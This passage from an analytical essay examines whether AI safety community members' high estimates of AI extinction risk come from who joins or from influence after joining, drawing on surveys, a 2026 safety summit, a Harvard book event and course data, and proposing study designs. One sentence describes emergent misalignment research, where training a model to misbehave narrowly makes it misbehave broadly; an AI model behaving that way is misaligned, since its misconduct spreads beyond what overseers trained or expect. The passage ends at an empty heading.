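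The sample may effectively be even smaller than 59. Ogburn points out that answers from people who affect each other contain less information than the same number of independent answers. If the correlation between any two attendees' answers were just 0.1, we could estimate the average from the 59 answers only about as precisely as from nine independent ones.

The example has other weaknesses. The researchers and the summit attendees answered different questions. The curve fits the survey only loosely. It puts 33% of researchers at 10% or more, but the actual share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. Its middle half is 12 points wide instead of 19. About 2.5% of the curve lies above 100%, an impossible probability, and those cases make up about 9% of the group chosen by selection. Counting them as 100%, as in the table, doesn't change the medians or middle halves but makes the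 means approximate.

The case for selection doesn't depend on the curve. In the December 2024 round of the survey, according to Portfolio, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10% across the three versions of the extinction question, and 26% gave at least 25%. About half of the roughly 760 researchers who gave at least 10% therefore gave at least 25%, so if a summit had drawn its guests at random from this group, their median answer would have been about 25%.

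The later survey also makes influence more plausible. The researchers' median was 10% by then, or odds of 1 to 9, so influence would only have to triple the odds to reach the summit's median.

The lowest answers at the summit rule out only the simplest version of each explanation. If selection worked through a strict threshold of 11.5%, nobody would have given a lower answer, but the lowest was 5%. If influence multiplied everyone's odds by 6.33, about seven of the 59 should have given less than 5%, and none did. But real invitations do not depend on a strict threshold, and real influence does not affect everyone equally, so either selection or influence could still explain the gap.

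Either explanation can fit the answers perfectly. To explain them by selection, we divide the share of attendees who gave each estimate by the share of researchers who gave it, and assume that a researcher's chance of being invited was proportional to the result. To explain them by influence, we rank both groups from least to most worried and assume that the summit moved each researcher to the estimate of the attendee at the same point in the ranking. As long as some researchers hold each view found at the summit, both methods reproduce the attendees' answers exactly, whatever they are. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right by studying the two sets of answers more closely, and need to know what happened to particular people.

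### Designs that could separate the causes

Several kinds of study could distinguish selection from influence. The table shows what each would find in the simplest cases, where only one of them explains the whole gap.

| Study | If selection explains the gap | If influence explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline views | Future members already give high estimates before first contact | Future members start with the same estimates as other researchers |
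| Panel data | Estimates rise no faster among people who join than among outsiders | Estimates rise faster among people who join |
| Random assignment to contact | People with and without contact give the same estimates afterwards | People with contact give higher estimates |
| Moves between offices | People keep their estimates when they move | Estimates shift towards those of the new office |
| Near-misses in admission | Applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed out agree a year later | Those who got in give higher estimates |
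| Departures | People keep their estimates after leaving | Estimates fall after people leave, if pressure was keeping them up |

#### Baseline views and panel data

Asking people for their baseline views is the most direct test of selection, but it is hard to reach them early enough. A fellowship could ask on its application form, but many applicants will have read LessWrong for years, and they may write what they think the reviewers want to see. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collected estimates before and after the Harvard event. The first answers are a baseline only for the event, since people who come to hear about a book on AI extinction may well know the argument already.

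Panel data, which record the same people's answers at two or more dates, would show whether members had changed their minds. The panel would need to include people who never join, because estimates can rise among members and outsiders alike. The median estimate among machine learning researchers doubled between 2023 and the end of 2024, and probably few of them joined the concerned network in that time. Suppose a typical new member went from 10% to 25% while a typical outsider went from 5% to 10%. The member's rise is three times as large in percentage points, but the member's odds tripled while the outsider's roughly doubled. How much of the rise we attribute to joining would depend partly on which scale we used.

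Even then, people might join because they had already begun to worry. In that case, their estimates would have kept rising even if they hadn't joined, just as Pat and Lee would have kept gaining weight if they had never met. Several rounds of answers from before they joined would help us see whether the rise had already started.

A suitable panel may already exist. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. To be useful here, the panel would need to include enough people who join the network between rounds, and to ask them for their own views. One of its questions about AI progress instead asked experts to predict what the panel would say. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario,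 then corrected it after criticism. An expert's answer to such a question could change from one year to the next because she had changed her mind about her colleagues rather than about AI.

#### Random assignment to contact

Random assignment solves the problem of the hidden trait because chance decides who meets people in the community. A popular course on AI safety could hold a lottery among its qualified applicants, then ask winners and losers a year later to estimate the risk from AI. Readiness to accept strange conclusions would be about equally common in both groups, even if nobody measured it.

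The economist Bruce Sacerdote's study of college roommates, *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (2001), is a good model. It uses data on nearly 1,600 students at Dartmouth College, which assigned first-year roommates essentially at random after taking account of a few habits, such as smoking and staying up late. When a roommate's grade average was one point higher, a student's own average was about 0.12 points higher. Roommates also affected each other's decisions to join fraternities, but not their choice of major.

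People can thus influence each other in one decision but not in another, so we can't use a study of grades to estimate how much colleagues affect each other's views on AI. Even with random assignment at Dartmouth, a noisy corridor could have lowered both roommates' grades, which would look like influence. Sacerdote could partly avoid this problem by using roommates' academic records from before they arrived.

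A lottery for places on an AI safety course would measure the course's effect only on people who apply to such courses, and they might be unusually easy or hard to persuade. Some losers would find another way in, perhaps through a friend's reading group, which would make the effect look smaller. If the winners did become more worried, we would still not know whether arguments, pressure or new facts were responsible. A second lottery could help separate these causes by giving some of the losers the same reading to do at home, without the other participants. Experiments on AI risk have mostly used short exposure to arguments, which is far easier to arrange than months among worried colleagues.

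#### Moves, near-misses and departures

Where researchers cannot use a lottery to decide who joins a group, they can sometimes study people's ordinary careers instead. It is unclear whether anyone has studied AI risk estimates in these ways.

People who move between organisations are useful evidence because the person stays the same while their colleagues change. In the 2021 survey, the median estimate was 26% at OpenAI and 70% at MIRI. If researchers who moved from OpenAI to MIRI typically started at 26% and ended near 70%, influence would be a likely explanation. If they had been at 70% all along, that would favour selection. The main problem is that people often move because their views are already changing. A researcher who grows alarmed at OpenAI in the spring and joins MIRI in the autumn will look as if MIRI had persuaded her, unless someone asked for her estimate in the summer. Such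 moves are also very rare, and the people who make them may not be typical.

Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected offers a larger sample. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and admits everyone with 80 points or more. People with 79 and 81 points are probably much alike, so a large difference in their estimates a year later would be good evidence that the fellowship influenced them. The comparison works only if reviewers stick to the scores and don't, for example, bend the rule for an applicant who seems especially worried. The most determined rejected applicants will also apply elsewhere.

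The samples would have to be large because people's estimates vary so much. The standard deviation in the 2023 survey was 23 percentage points, so a study would need about 330 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, or about 83 on each side for a ten-point effect. Asking all applicants for their estimates when they apply would reduce these numbers considerably.

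A fellowship could also compare its current fellows with people it has admitted who have not yet started. They have passed the same selection but have not spent three months in the office, though they may have started reading in preparation. Shalizi and Thomas describe a similar idea in a study by Elwert and Christakis of how a wife's death affects her husband's health. The study compared the effect of a wife's death with that of an ex-wife's, assuming that men had chosen both in much the same way but that only the current wife's death would affect them.

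Studying people who leave the community is most useful for telling whether social pressure or argument made them worried. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 30% because her colleagues expect it has less reason to do so once she works at a bank, while someone convinced by an argument would still find it convincing there. The test is imperfect because people who leave may keep their old friends or stick to a number they have defended in public. Others leave because they have already stopped believing in the risk. If many do, a survey of current members will show more worry than one that also includes those who left.

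All of these studies would work equally well for sceptics. A university could ask new doctoral students in machine learning, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, to estimate the risk from AI, then ask both groups again three years later. If the students' estimates fell from 10% to 3% while the applicants' stayed at 10%, the department would be partly responsible for the students' low estimates. We would then have to ask whether the students had come to understand these systems better or had learned not to voice concern in front of a supervisor.

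## Testing for selection: views before joining, invitations and departures

Selection would not have to be very strong to produce the gap. In the December 2024 survey of machine learning researchers, 26% put the risk at 25% or more, and at the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders at least half did. If nobody changed their mind, researchers with estimates that high would have to be about 2.8 times as likely to attend the summit as the other 74%, because 74 divided by 26 is about 2.8. On the curve fitted to the 2023 answers, which were lower, they would have to be nearly six times as likely.

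A preference of that size can build up in stages. Suppose worried people are 1.4 times as likely as others to look into the field, 1.4 times as likely to get a place or an invitation, and 1.4 times as likely to stay. They would then be about 2.7 times as likely to end up in the field, even though the effect of each stage would look small. Most of the surveys that bear on these stages come from the effective altruism movement, and few of them measured views on the risk from AI itself.

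### First contact and first causes

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 16.3% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 80,000 Hours brought in 17% of newcomers in both 2018 and 2019, while LessWrong had clearly declined as a source of newcomers.

How someone joined doesn't show what they believed at the time. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* divides people who came through friends into those whose friends convinced them and those who already held the ideas, or accepted them easily, and only learned the movement's name. The first case is influence and the second is closer to selection, but both groups would give the same answer to a survey question about how they joined.

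The causes people favoured when they joined are more informative. When respondents to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* had to choose one broad cause, 41% chose the long-term future, which included catastrophic and existential risks. Only 45% of this group said they had kept the same cause since joining. Among all respondents who had changed cause, 57% had first favoured global poverty, the most common answer, followed by climate change at 11%.

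If prior worry about AI explained everything, we would expect most of these people to have arrived with catastrophic risk as their main concern. Most apparently did not. They also joined a movement that was then largely about something else, since global health and poverty dominated its early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

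But a person's first cause doesn't reliably show how risky they thought AI was before joining. A student in 2014 could have put the risk from AI at 20% and still given her money to malaria charities, because she saw nothing useful to do about AI. The survey also covers the whole movement, and "the long-term future" includes pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who moved from nuclear weapons to AI would count as having changed cause, even if she had feared human extinction all along.

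The causes people prioritize vary with how they got involved. Those who got involved through 80,000 Hours had about 1.9 times the odds of giving AI risk a higher priority, and those who came through The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to the global poor, had 2.3 times the odds of rating poverty higher. People who already cared about poverty may have sought out a poverty charity, but an adviser who recommended AI careers to people with no strong views would produce the same kind of difference. The statistical models behind these figures explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's ratings.

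Respondents also reported these first causes from memory, after more than three years in the movement on average. Someone who now works on AI may remember worrying about it sooner than she did, which would make selection look stronger than it was. Others may exaggerate how little they used to care, because a change of mind makes a better story. *Have EA priorities changed over time?* avoids this problem by comparing the same people's answers from 2015 and 2017, but those answers were also about causes.

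*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, describes a survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2023 of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four biggest influences on their careers without seeing a list. A university group came up in 25% of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20% and Yudkowsky's writing in 11%. This is evidence about careers more than beliefs, since a person could worry for years before a university group showed her that she could do something about it.

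The eight life stories in the same post are more revealing. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. Catherine joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, made friends who cared about AI safety, argued with them and became interested. Aric left a workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. Adam had known from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but thought it was more than a lifetime away. He became convinced the problem was urgent after joining a reading group at Harvard, as language models kept improving.

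Max is a clear case of selection. Arguments seem to have influenced Catherine and Aric, while Adam's story combines prior worry, new friends and evidence also available to outsiders. None of the stories includes an estimate of the risk, though. Asya was also arguing that programmes like these change people's careers, so the examples may lean towards influence.

Application forms would often come too late to record people's baseline views. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on a 2020 survey of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. They had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and 9% had by 16.

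Newcomers today may also differ from those of 2019. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, many people are already worried about AI before anyone tries to persuade them. If so, worry itself could affect who joins more strongly now than the older surveys suggest.

### Attitudes without membership

Some people may arrive with no view about AI but with a temperament that makes them easy to persuade. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, looked for such people among 938 students at New York University. Only 7.4% could explain what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, 8.8% counted as very sympathetic, meaning they agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on willingness to help distant strangers and on concern for doing the most good with limited resources.

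Only 14.5% of the very sympathetic students had known what the movement was, so membership cannot be the only source of these attitudes. But the attitudes are far more common among members. When researchers gave the same two scales to 226 effective altruists, 81% averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both, compared with 14% of 534 Americans on an online work platform. Selection on attitudes probably explains much of this difference, though time in the movement may also raise people's scores.

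However, these attitudes are only weakly connected with worry about AI. The students read an argument that making AI safe might be one of the world's most important problems, because some experts consider uncontrolled AI the biggest extinction risk. They rated its plausibility at 3.9 out of 7 on average. Agreement with effective altruism correlated with that rating at 0.15, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation.

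Students who already knew of effective altruism did not find the AI argument more plausible than other students did. Only about 70 students knew of the movement, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, we would expect to see some difference if worry about AI often led students to the movement, or if knowing a little about it were enough to make them worried.

Caviola and colleagues asked students how likely humanity was to go extinct this century from any cause, but did not ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The median answer was 15%. The students had just read an estimate of one in six, or about 17%, so their answers can't serve as a baseline.

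About half of the students (51%) put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but nearly half of that group did not consider reducing existential risk a global priority. Interest in the movement also fell once it required effort. A newsletter appealed to 27% of the students, but 2.3% clicked on the link, and the organisers found two new subscribers with New York University addresses.

So a high estimate of the risk from AI is not enough to make someone join. People who join probably also have more spare time, more ambition, friends who are already involved, or a greater willingness to act on abstract arguments. Some of these traits may be correlated with a higher estimate, but the survey gives little reason to think they all are.

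### Who gets invited

The sharpest dispute about invitations came after the summit's results were published, showing a median of 25%. One commenter objected that the organisers had heavily selected guests for agreement with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views (the effective altruism movement and two shared offices, in Berkeley and Oxford). The commenter thought such people account for perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also complained about the reading list, which featured memos by prominent members on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The organisers then polled the guests on their priorities.

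An organiser agreed that the first point was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had much less effect. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many guests had probably answered the survey before reading much, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point about the guest list, because the network's other groups, such as MIRI's circle and the campaigners for a pause, also care about existential risk, so an event on that subject need not favour one of them. One attendee thought about half of the groups the commenter had listed were decently represented.

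The memos probably affected the 25% figure less than they affected answers about which risks deserved more money and effort. On that question, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more for the danger the memos had stressed. Reading about a seizure of power could also have raised estimates of permanent disempowerment, if guests counted rule by a small group of people as disempowerment. The organisers did not publish a comparison between people who answered before reading the memos and those who answered after.

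The guest list could have raised or lowered the median of 25%. An event for people who work on existential risk will attract few who think the risk is negligible, so the guests were bound to be more worried than machine learning researchers. But leaving out people from MIRI's circle would have lowered the median, since MIRI's staff were the most worried group in the 2021 survey. Inviting more academics would presumably have lowered it too. The organisers may therefore have picked people who agreed with each other without making the network look more worried than it is.

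Invitations may also favour people who expect advanced AI soon. As another commenter pointed out, someone who thinks it is very far away has less reason to become an AI safety leader. At the summit, people who expected it sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk (correlation −0.25). Choosing guests who expected it one standard deviation earlier would therefore raise the average estimate by only about six percentage points. The effect could be larger among people in general, because the guests already resembled each other.

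Fellowships and funders make similar choices every year, and these affect far more people than one summit. Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS and Constellation, among others. The team's remit is roughly to increase the talent "aiming to prevent unprecedented, globally catastrophic events". People with very different estimates of the risk can share that aim. An applicant who puts the risk at 2% may well consider reducing it worth a career, but someone who puts it at 0.001% would probably not apply.

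People also find jobs through personal contacts. Max got a teaching position from someone he met at a retreat and later a job offer from someone he got to know during an internship. Aric joined 80,000 Hours because a colleague from an earlier teaching programme had enjoyed working with him. If people recommend those whose company they enjoy, and they enjoy the company of people who think as they do, these recommendations may have much the same effect as screening for beliefs.

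Funders have sometimes paid for disagreement. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six prizes totalling $225,000 for essays with new considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and AI risk. But these prizes are weak evidence of a sceptic's chances of getting a salary. A better test would compare the success rates of equally qualified applicants with high and low estimates of AI risk.

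### Who leaves

Departures could make a group more worried without anyone changing their mind. In the section on causes in *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Schmiess found that more engaged members gave more support to causes such as AI risk and less to near-term ones such as poverty. Involvement may have changed their priorities, but one reader doubted this because many of the reader's acquaintances had lost interest in the movement, partly because it had turned from concrete benefits to what they saw as speculation.

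One of the survey's researchers agreed that such departures could explain part of the pattern. In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for their declining interest. Among the most engaged members in 2020, those who had joined earlier were visibly less supportive of near-term causes than recent arrivals. That would happen if supporters of those causes kept leaving, but gradual persuasion could have the same effect.

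To distinguish switching causes from leaving the movement, the researcher suggested estimating how many supporters of near-term causes would switch if nobody left, then checking whether their numbers fall faster than that. For example, if 10 out of 100 would normally switch in a year, 90 should remain. If a later survey finds only 75, the missing 15 have probably left the movement or stopped answering surveys.

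None of these surveys asked people who had left how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, so we can't tell from them whether leavers had lower estimates than those who stayed. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey of people interested in long-term work consists mainly of success stories, with very little about those who started on the same path and then left it.

Many people may also leave for reasons other than disagreement. A reader of the New York University results reported that most members of university effective altruism clubs drift away into fairly ordinary careers, although they presumably still agree with the basic ideas. If people leave because they want a different job, the average estimate among those who remain need not change.

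Even very uneven departures would have a limited effect at first. Suppose a hundred people join, half with an estimate of 10% and half with 30%, for an average of 20%. If 60% of the less worried and 20% of the more worried leave, the average among those who remain rises to 23%. After a second round at the same rates, it is 26%. The leaders at a summit have stayed through many such rounds, so departures could have raised the average more among them than among recent recruits.

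### Selection among sceptics

Selection affects sceptics too. A student who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, so machine learning may attract people who are less worried than average. People who think the risk is tiny also have little reason to study it. If few of them do, the people who know most about the risk will mostly be those who were worried to begin with, whether or not the risk is real.

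The same could be true of forecasters. In one online discussion of why AI safety researchers give higher risk estimates than forecasters, a commenter pointed out that a forecaster who came to believe in the danger might already have switched to AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be more sceptical on average, even if none of them had changed their mind.

Such a filter could have a large effect. Suppose people who would put the risk at 25% or more are half as likely as others to go into machine learning. In December 2024, 26% of researchers gave such estimates, so 41% of the wider pool they came from would hold that view. That share would be closer to the one at the summit, which was at least half, than to the one among researchers.

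There is little evidence that worried people avoid machine learning. Caviola and colleagues found no reliable difference between computer and data science students and other students in how plausible they considered the argument about AI. The computing students were slightly more likely to accept the general argument about existential risk. But they answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few people would have chosen a degree with AI catastrophe in mind. Most of the computing students will also never become machine learning researchers.

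Worry can also draw people into the field. Marius, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo, received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He then took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. If many people are like him, the profession contains some worried researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

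It is more plausible that sceptics have spent less time on the question. Few of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines. But even those who had gave estimates well below the summit's median, so thinking more about the question does not reliably lead researchers to the network's view. This comparison would be misleading, though, if many researchers who became alarmed had already left for AI safety.

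Readers can add another filter when they choose experts. In a separate exchange about risk estimates, one commenter took opinions seriously only from people who had shown they could reason about strange futures, and could not think of any who put the risk below about 10%. A second commenter replied that capable people who considered the subject a poor use of their time would never have shown this ability. The second commenter had never shown an ability to reason about tax policy for the same reason. Choosing experts this way would exclude many sceptics before anyone compared their arguments.

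### How much of the gap selection can explain

Selection probably explains a good part of the gap between the summit's attendees and machine learning researchers. The summit was invitation-only, its subject was existential risk, and an organiser accepted that the guests shared a broad outlook. People with high estimates could plausibly have been three times as likely as other researchers to attend. That would be enough to account for the December 2024 figures, although differences in question wording make the calculation rough.

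Prior worry is a weaker explanation for the views of the wider network. Most effective altruists who favoured the long-term future in 2019 said they had changed cause since joining. Something probably raised their concern about AI after their first contact with the community, unless their memories are badly wrong or they were already worried about AI while working on other problems. Selection may still have mattered by bringing in people unusually willing to accept strange conclusions.

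In that case, the gap does not divide neatly between selection and influence. Suppose open-minded people who join the network rise from 5% to 25%, while open-minded people who never meet it stay at 5%, as do more conventional people who spend a year in it. The whole twenty-point rise depends on both the kind of person who joined and what happened to them afterwards.

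## Testing for influence: whether contact changes estimates

The best-controlled evidence on influence comes from the briefest contact. The evidence is weaker for longer contact, which is the kind members of the concerned network mostly have.

### A few minutes of reading

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics. Another 9% worked in AI safety, most of them recruited from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each then read one of four short texts, randomly assigned, and rated the statements again.

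Three of the texts were warnings. In one, Stuart Russell of Berkeley summarised the fear that AI will not share human aims. Another came from Bill Joy's older essay, which is mostly about dangerous technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, with no mention of extinction or human-level machines.

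Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. People who had read the WIRED article responded much like those who had read a warning.

With about 22 readers per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Even if people's first and second ratings were closely correlated (at 0.8, say), it would probably have missed a difference of less than half a point between the warnings and the control. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. So five minutes of reading probably doesn't close most of that gap, but the experiment could easily have missed a text that closed a fifth of it. The ratings are also coarse, so someone whose estimate rose from 2% to 4% might not change any of them.

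Field suggests that the readers held settled worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Some had objections ready. One complained that the text would "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another that it contained no evidence. But five minutes may be too short to change an expert's mind about anything.

Another part of the same survey seems to support influence. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41%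 of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the literature.

That may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample know these terms from their work, so they alone would produce some of the association. The association is also weak, since the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. In the only part of the survey where people were randomly assigned what to read, reading made little difference.

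A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, appears to contradict this. He gave 100 Americans about three minutes of reading on catastrophic risks, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. However, he had no control text and did not measure their concern beforehand. Instead, he asked them afterwards how the reading had affected them, so participants who wanted to be helpful would naturally say they were more concerned. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who by his account had listened to months of talk about AI risks.

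Part of the difference could still come from the readers themselves. Members of the public may never have thought about the subject, while many machine learning researchers have at least a rough opinion to defend. We can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference this explains and how much comes from the way the question was asked.

### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 is a more useful test, because the organisers asked the audience for probabilities before and after. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin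 and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous poll both times. They chose from seven bands, such as 20–40%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each band to calculate averages. The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

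| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may well be chance. The shrinking rise across the other three groups is more solid, and it is what we would expect if arguments influence people, because someone who has already heard an argument learns less from hearing it again.

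The audience was already far more worried than other groups before Soares spoke. In 2023, machine learning researchers gave a mean answer of 16.2% to the question that he and Kestin adapted. The audience's mean was 34 points higher than that before the talk and 41 points higher afterward, so about five-sixths of the final gap existed beforehand. Using medians, 45 points of the final 65-point gap did. Whatever led these people to attend therefore explains more of the difference than the talk does.

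We can't credit all 34 points to selection, though, because the assumption of "unimpeded" development and the later date probably raised the answers too. A second question avoids the wording problem because both groups responded to the same sentence, a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with around 40% of students in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). The talk raised the audience's figure to 96%, although it had little room to rise.

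Earlier influence could have brought people to the talk. Of the 89, 82% said they had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. If hearing the arguments had made them worried, those who had heard the most should have arrived with the highest estimates, but estimates before the talk did not differ significantly with familiarity.

Taken at face value, this favours selection, but it may mainly reflect who goes to such talks. People who have barely heard of the arguments probably won't attend unless something already worries them, while those who have read several books on the subject might attend out of curiosity or to disagree. Familiarity could therefore raise estimates in the general population and still show no association with them among the audience.

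The rise in the mean after the talk corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.3. The same multiplier would move an ordinary researcher from 5% to 6.4%, and about seven such talks would bring her to the safety summit's 25%. Later talks would presumably have less effect, if the pattern in the table holds. This is only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether a sceptical researcher would respond like a Harvard book audience.

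The study had no control group, but outside events are a small concern because little can have happened in the world between the two polls. Pressure to agree is a bigger problem, since people answered the second poll just after hearing Soares argue that everyone could die, perhaps with his supporters sitting beside them. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares also co-wrote the paper and had an obvious interest in the result. Nobody polled the audience again a month later.

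Confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. It could be, but being around people who agree with you also makes a belief feel more certain.

### Courses and fellowships

We should learn more about influence from months of contact than from a single evening. AI safety courses and fellowships could measure it by adding one question about risk to the forms participants fill out before and after the program, but such before-and-after estimates are hard to find.

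Organisers have mostly measured things other than changes in participants' estimates of AI risk. BlueDot Impact runs some of the best-known introductory courses, and its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) leads with how much work participants did. Half completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round, and 67% attended the eighth session. These measures are useful to teachers, but a participant could complete an excellent project without changing her estimate of the risk.

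Because a third of participants are missing by the eighth session, organisers who did ask for estimates would have to compare the same people's answers at both dates and contact those who left.

A baseline survey on the first day may also come too late. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the teachers chose students by their interest, their background and their score on a preliminary assignment. Applicants had to reproduce a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. A survey in the first class would therefore mix the effect of selecting interested students with the influence of the unsettling result they had already reproduced.

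Ordinary computing courses could also change how worried students are. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* found that students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely than others to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority. They chose the class, and may have done so because they thought AI would be important, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that technical knowledge alone makes people sceptical of the danger, at least among undergraduates.

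### Years in the movement

The best source on longer contact is a small panel of effective altruists. *Have EA priorities changed over time?* compares the answers 184 people gave to the movement's survey in 2015 and 2017. Over that time, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if moves in both directions were equally likely.

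AI gained a net 29 people, more than any other cause. Other causes concerned with the far future gained 14, while global poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13. Still, 141 of the 184 members did not switch to or from AI over the two years.

The panel is better evidence of influence than most of what members say about themselves, because it doesn't rely on memory. Departures can't have produced the 36 upward moves, since those people were there at both dates, but they could have hidden some downward moves. For example, a member who thought the growing interest in AI was absurd and left in 2016 would be missing from the 2017 data.

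The panel's main weakness is that it includes no outsiders. AI was advancing quickly in those years (in March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players), and members may have been reacting to the news. Machine learning researchers provide only a rough comparison. Their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, despite six years of news. This makes it somewhat more likely that something within the movement changed members' priorities, though members may have drawn different conclusions from the same news than the researchers did.

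The panel also recorded members' priorities, not their estimates of the danger from AI. New jobs, new donors or growing doubts about other causes could have made AI a higher priority for a member without changing how dangerous she thought it was.

Comparing old and new members can mislead as a way to study change over longer periods. In 2017, about half of those who had discovered the movement by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, a larger share than among later arrivals. They may have become more worried with time, or the movement may have attracted a different sort of person in its early days. Newcomers' priorities can also change quickly from one survey to the next. In the 2015 survey, newcomers were less keen on poverty as a cause than veterans were, but in the 2017 survey they were keener.

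The 2019 survey was much larger but relied on respondents' memories. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Just over half of these had switched to prioritising the long-term future. Few had switched to global poverty, since 84% of those who now prioritised it said they had never changed cause.

If time in the movement steadily changed people's minds, those who had switched should have been members for much longer than those who hadn't. The difference was small, 3.6 years on average compared with 3.2. Depth of involvement seemed to matter more, because people who called themselves highly engaged were more likely to have switched. But switching can also increase engagement, because a member who adopts the causes that the most active people care about will find more events to attend and more jobs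 to apply for.

In the same survey, the odds of making AI risk a top priority were also about 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for other respondents, after adjustment for other characteristics. Rethink Priorities warn against reading too much into such figures. LessWrong has been about AI from early on, so it will have attracted many people for that reason.

Together, the panel and the recollections make it likely that years in the movement raise concern about AI. But we can't tell from them by how many percentage points, and we would need to know that to explain the gap.

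### How members come to think alike

People in long contact with the AI safety community are exposed to more than its arguments. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community whose efforts to recruit people and produce knowledge reinforce each other. They examine four areas where this happens: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

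They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and then finds forums where debates about the future of AI persuade her to work on its risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her biggest decisions also has growing influence over industry, universities and governments.

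At almost every step, the student gets reasons and company from the same source, so it is hard to say which changed her mind. For instance, when a respected forum member publishes a forecast, she can treat it as evidence about AI, but she also learns from it what sort of estimate people like her are supposed to have.

However, the student was already looking for like-minded people when she joined the group, so selection came before any influence. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how the community develops and maintains itself. Such a description can show how influence could work, but not how much anyone's estimate moved.

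### Borrowed numbers

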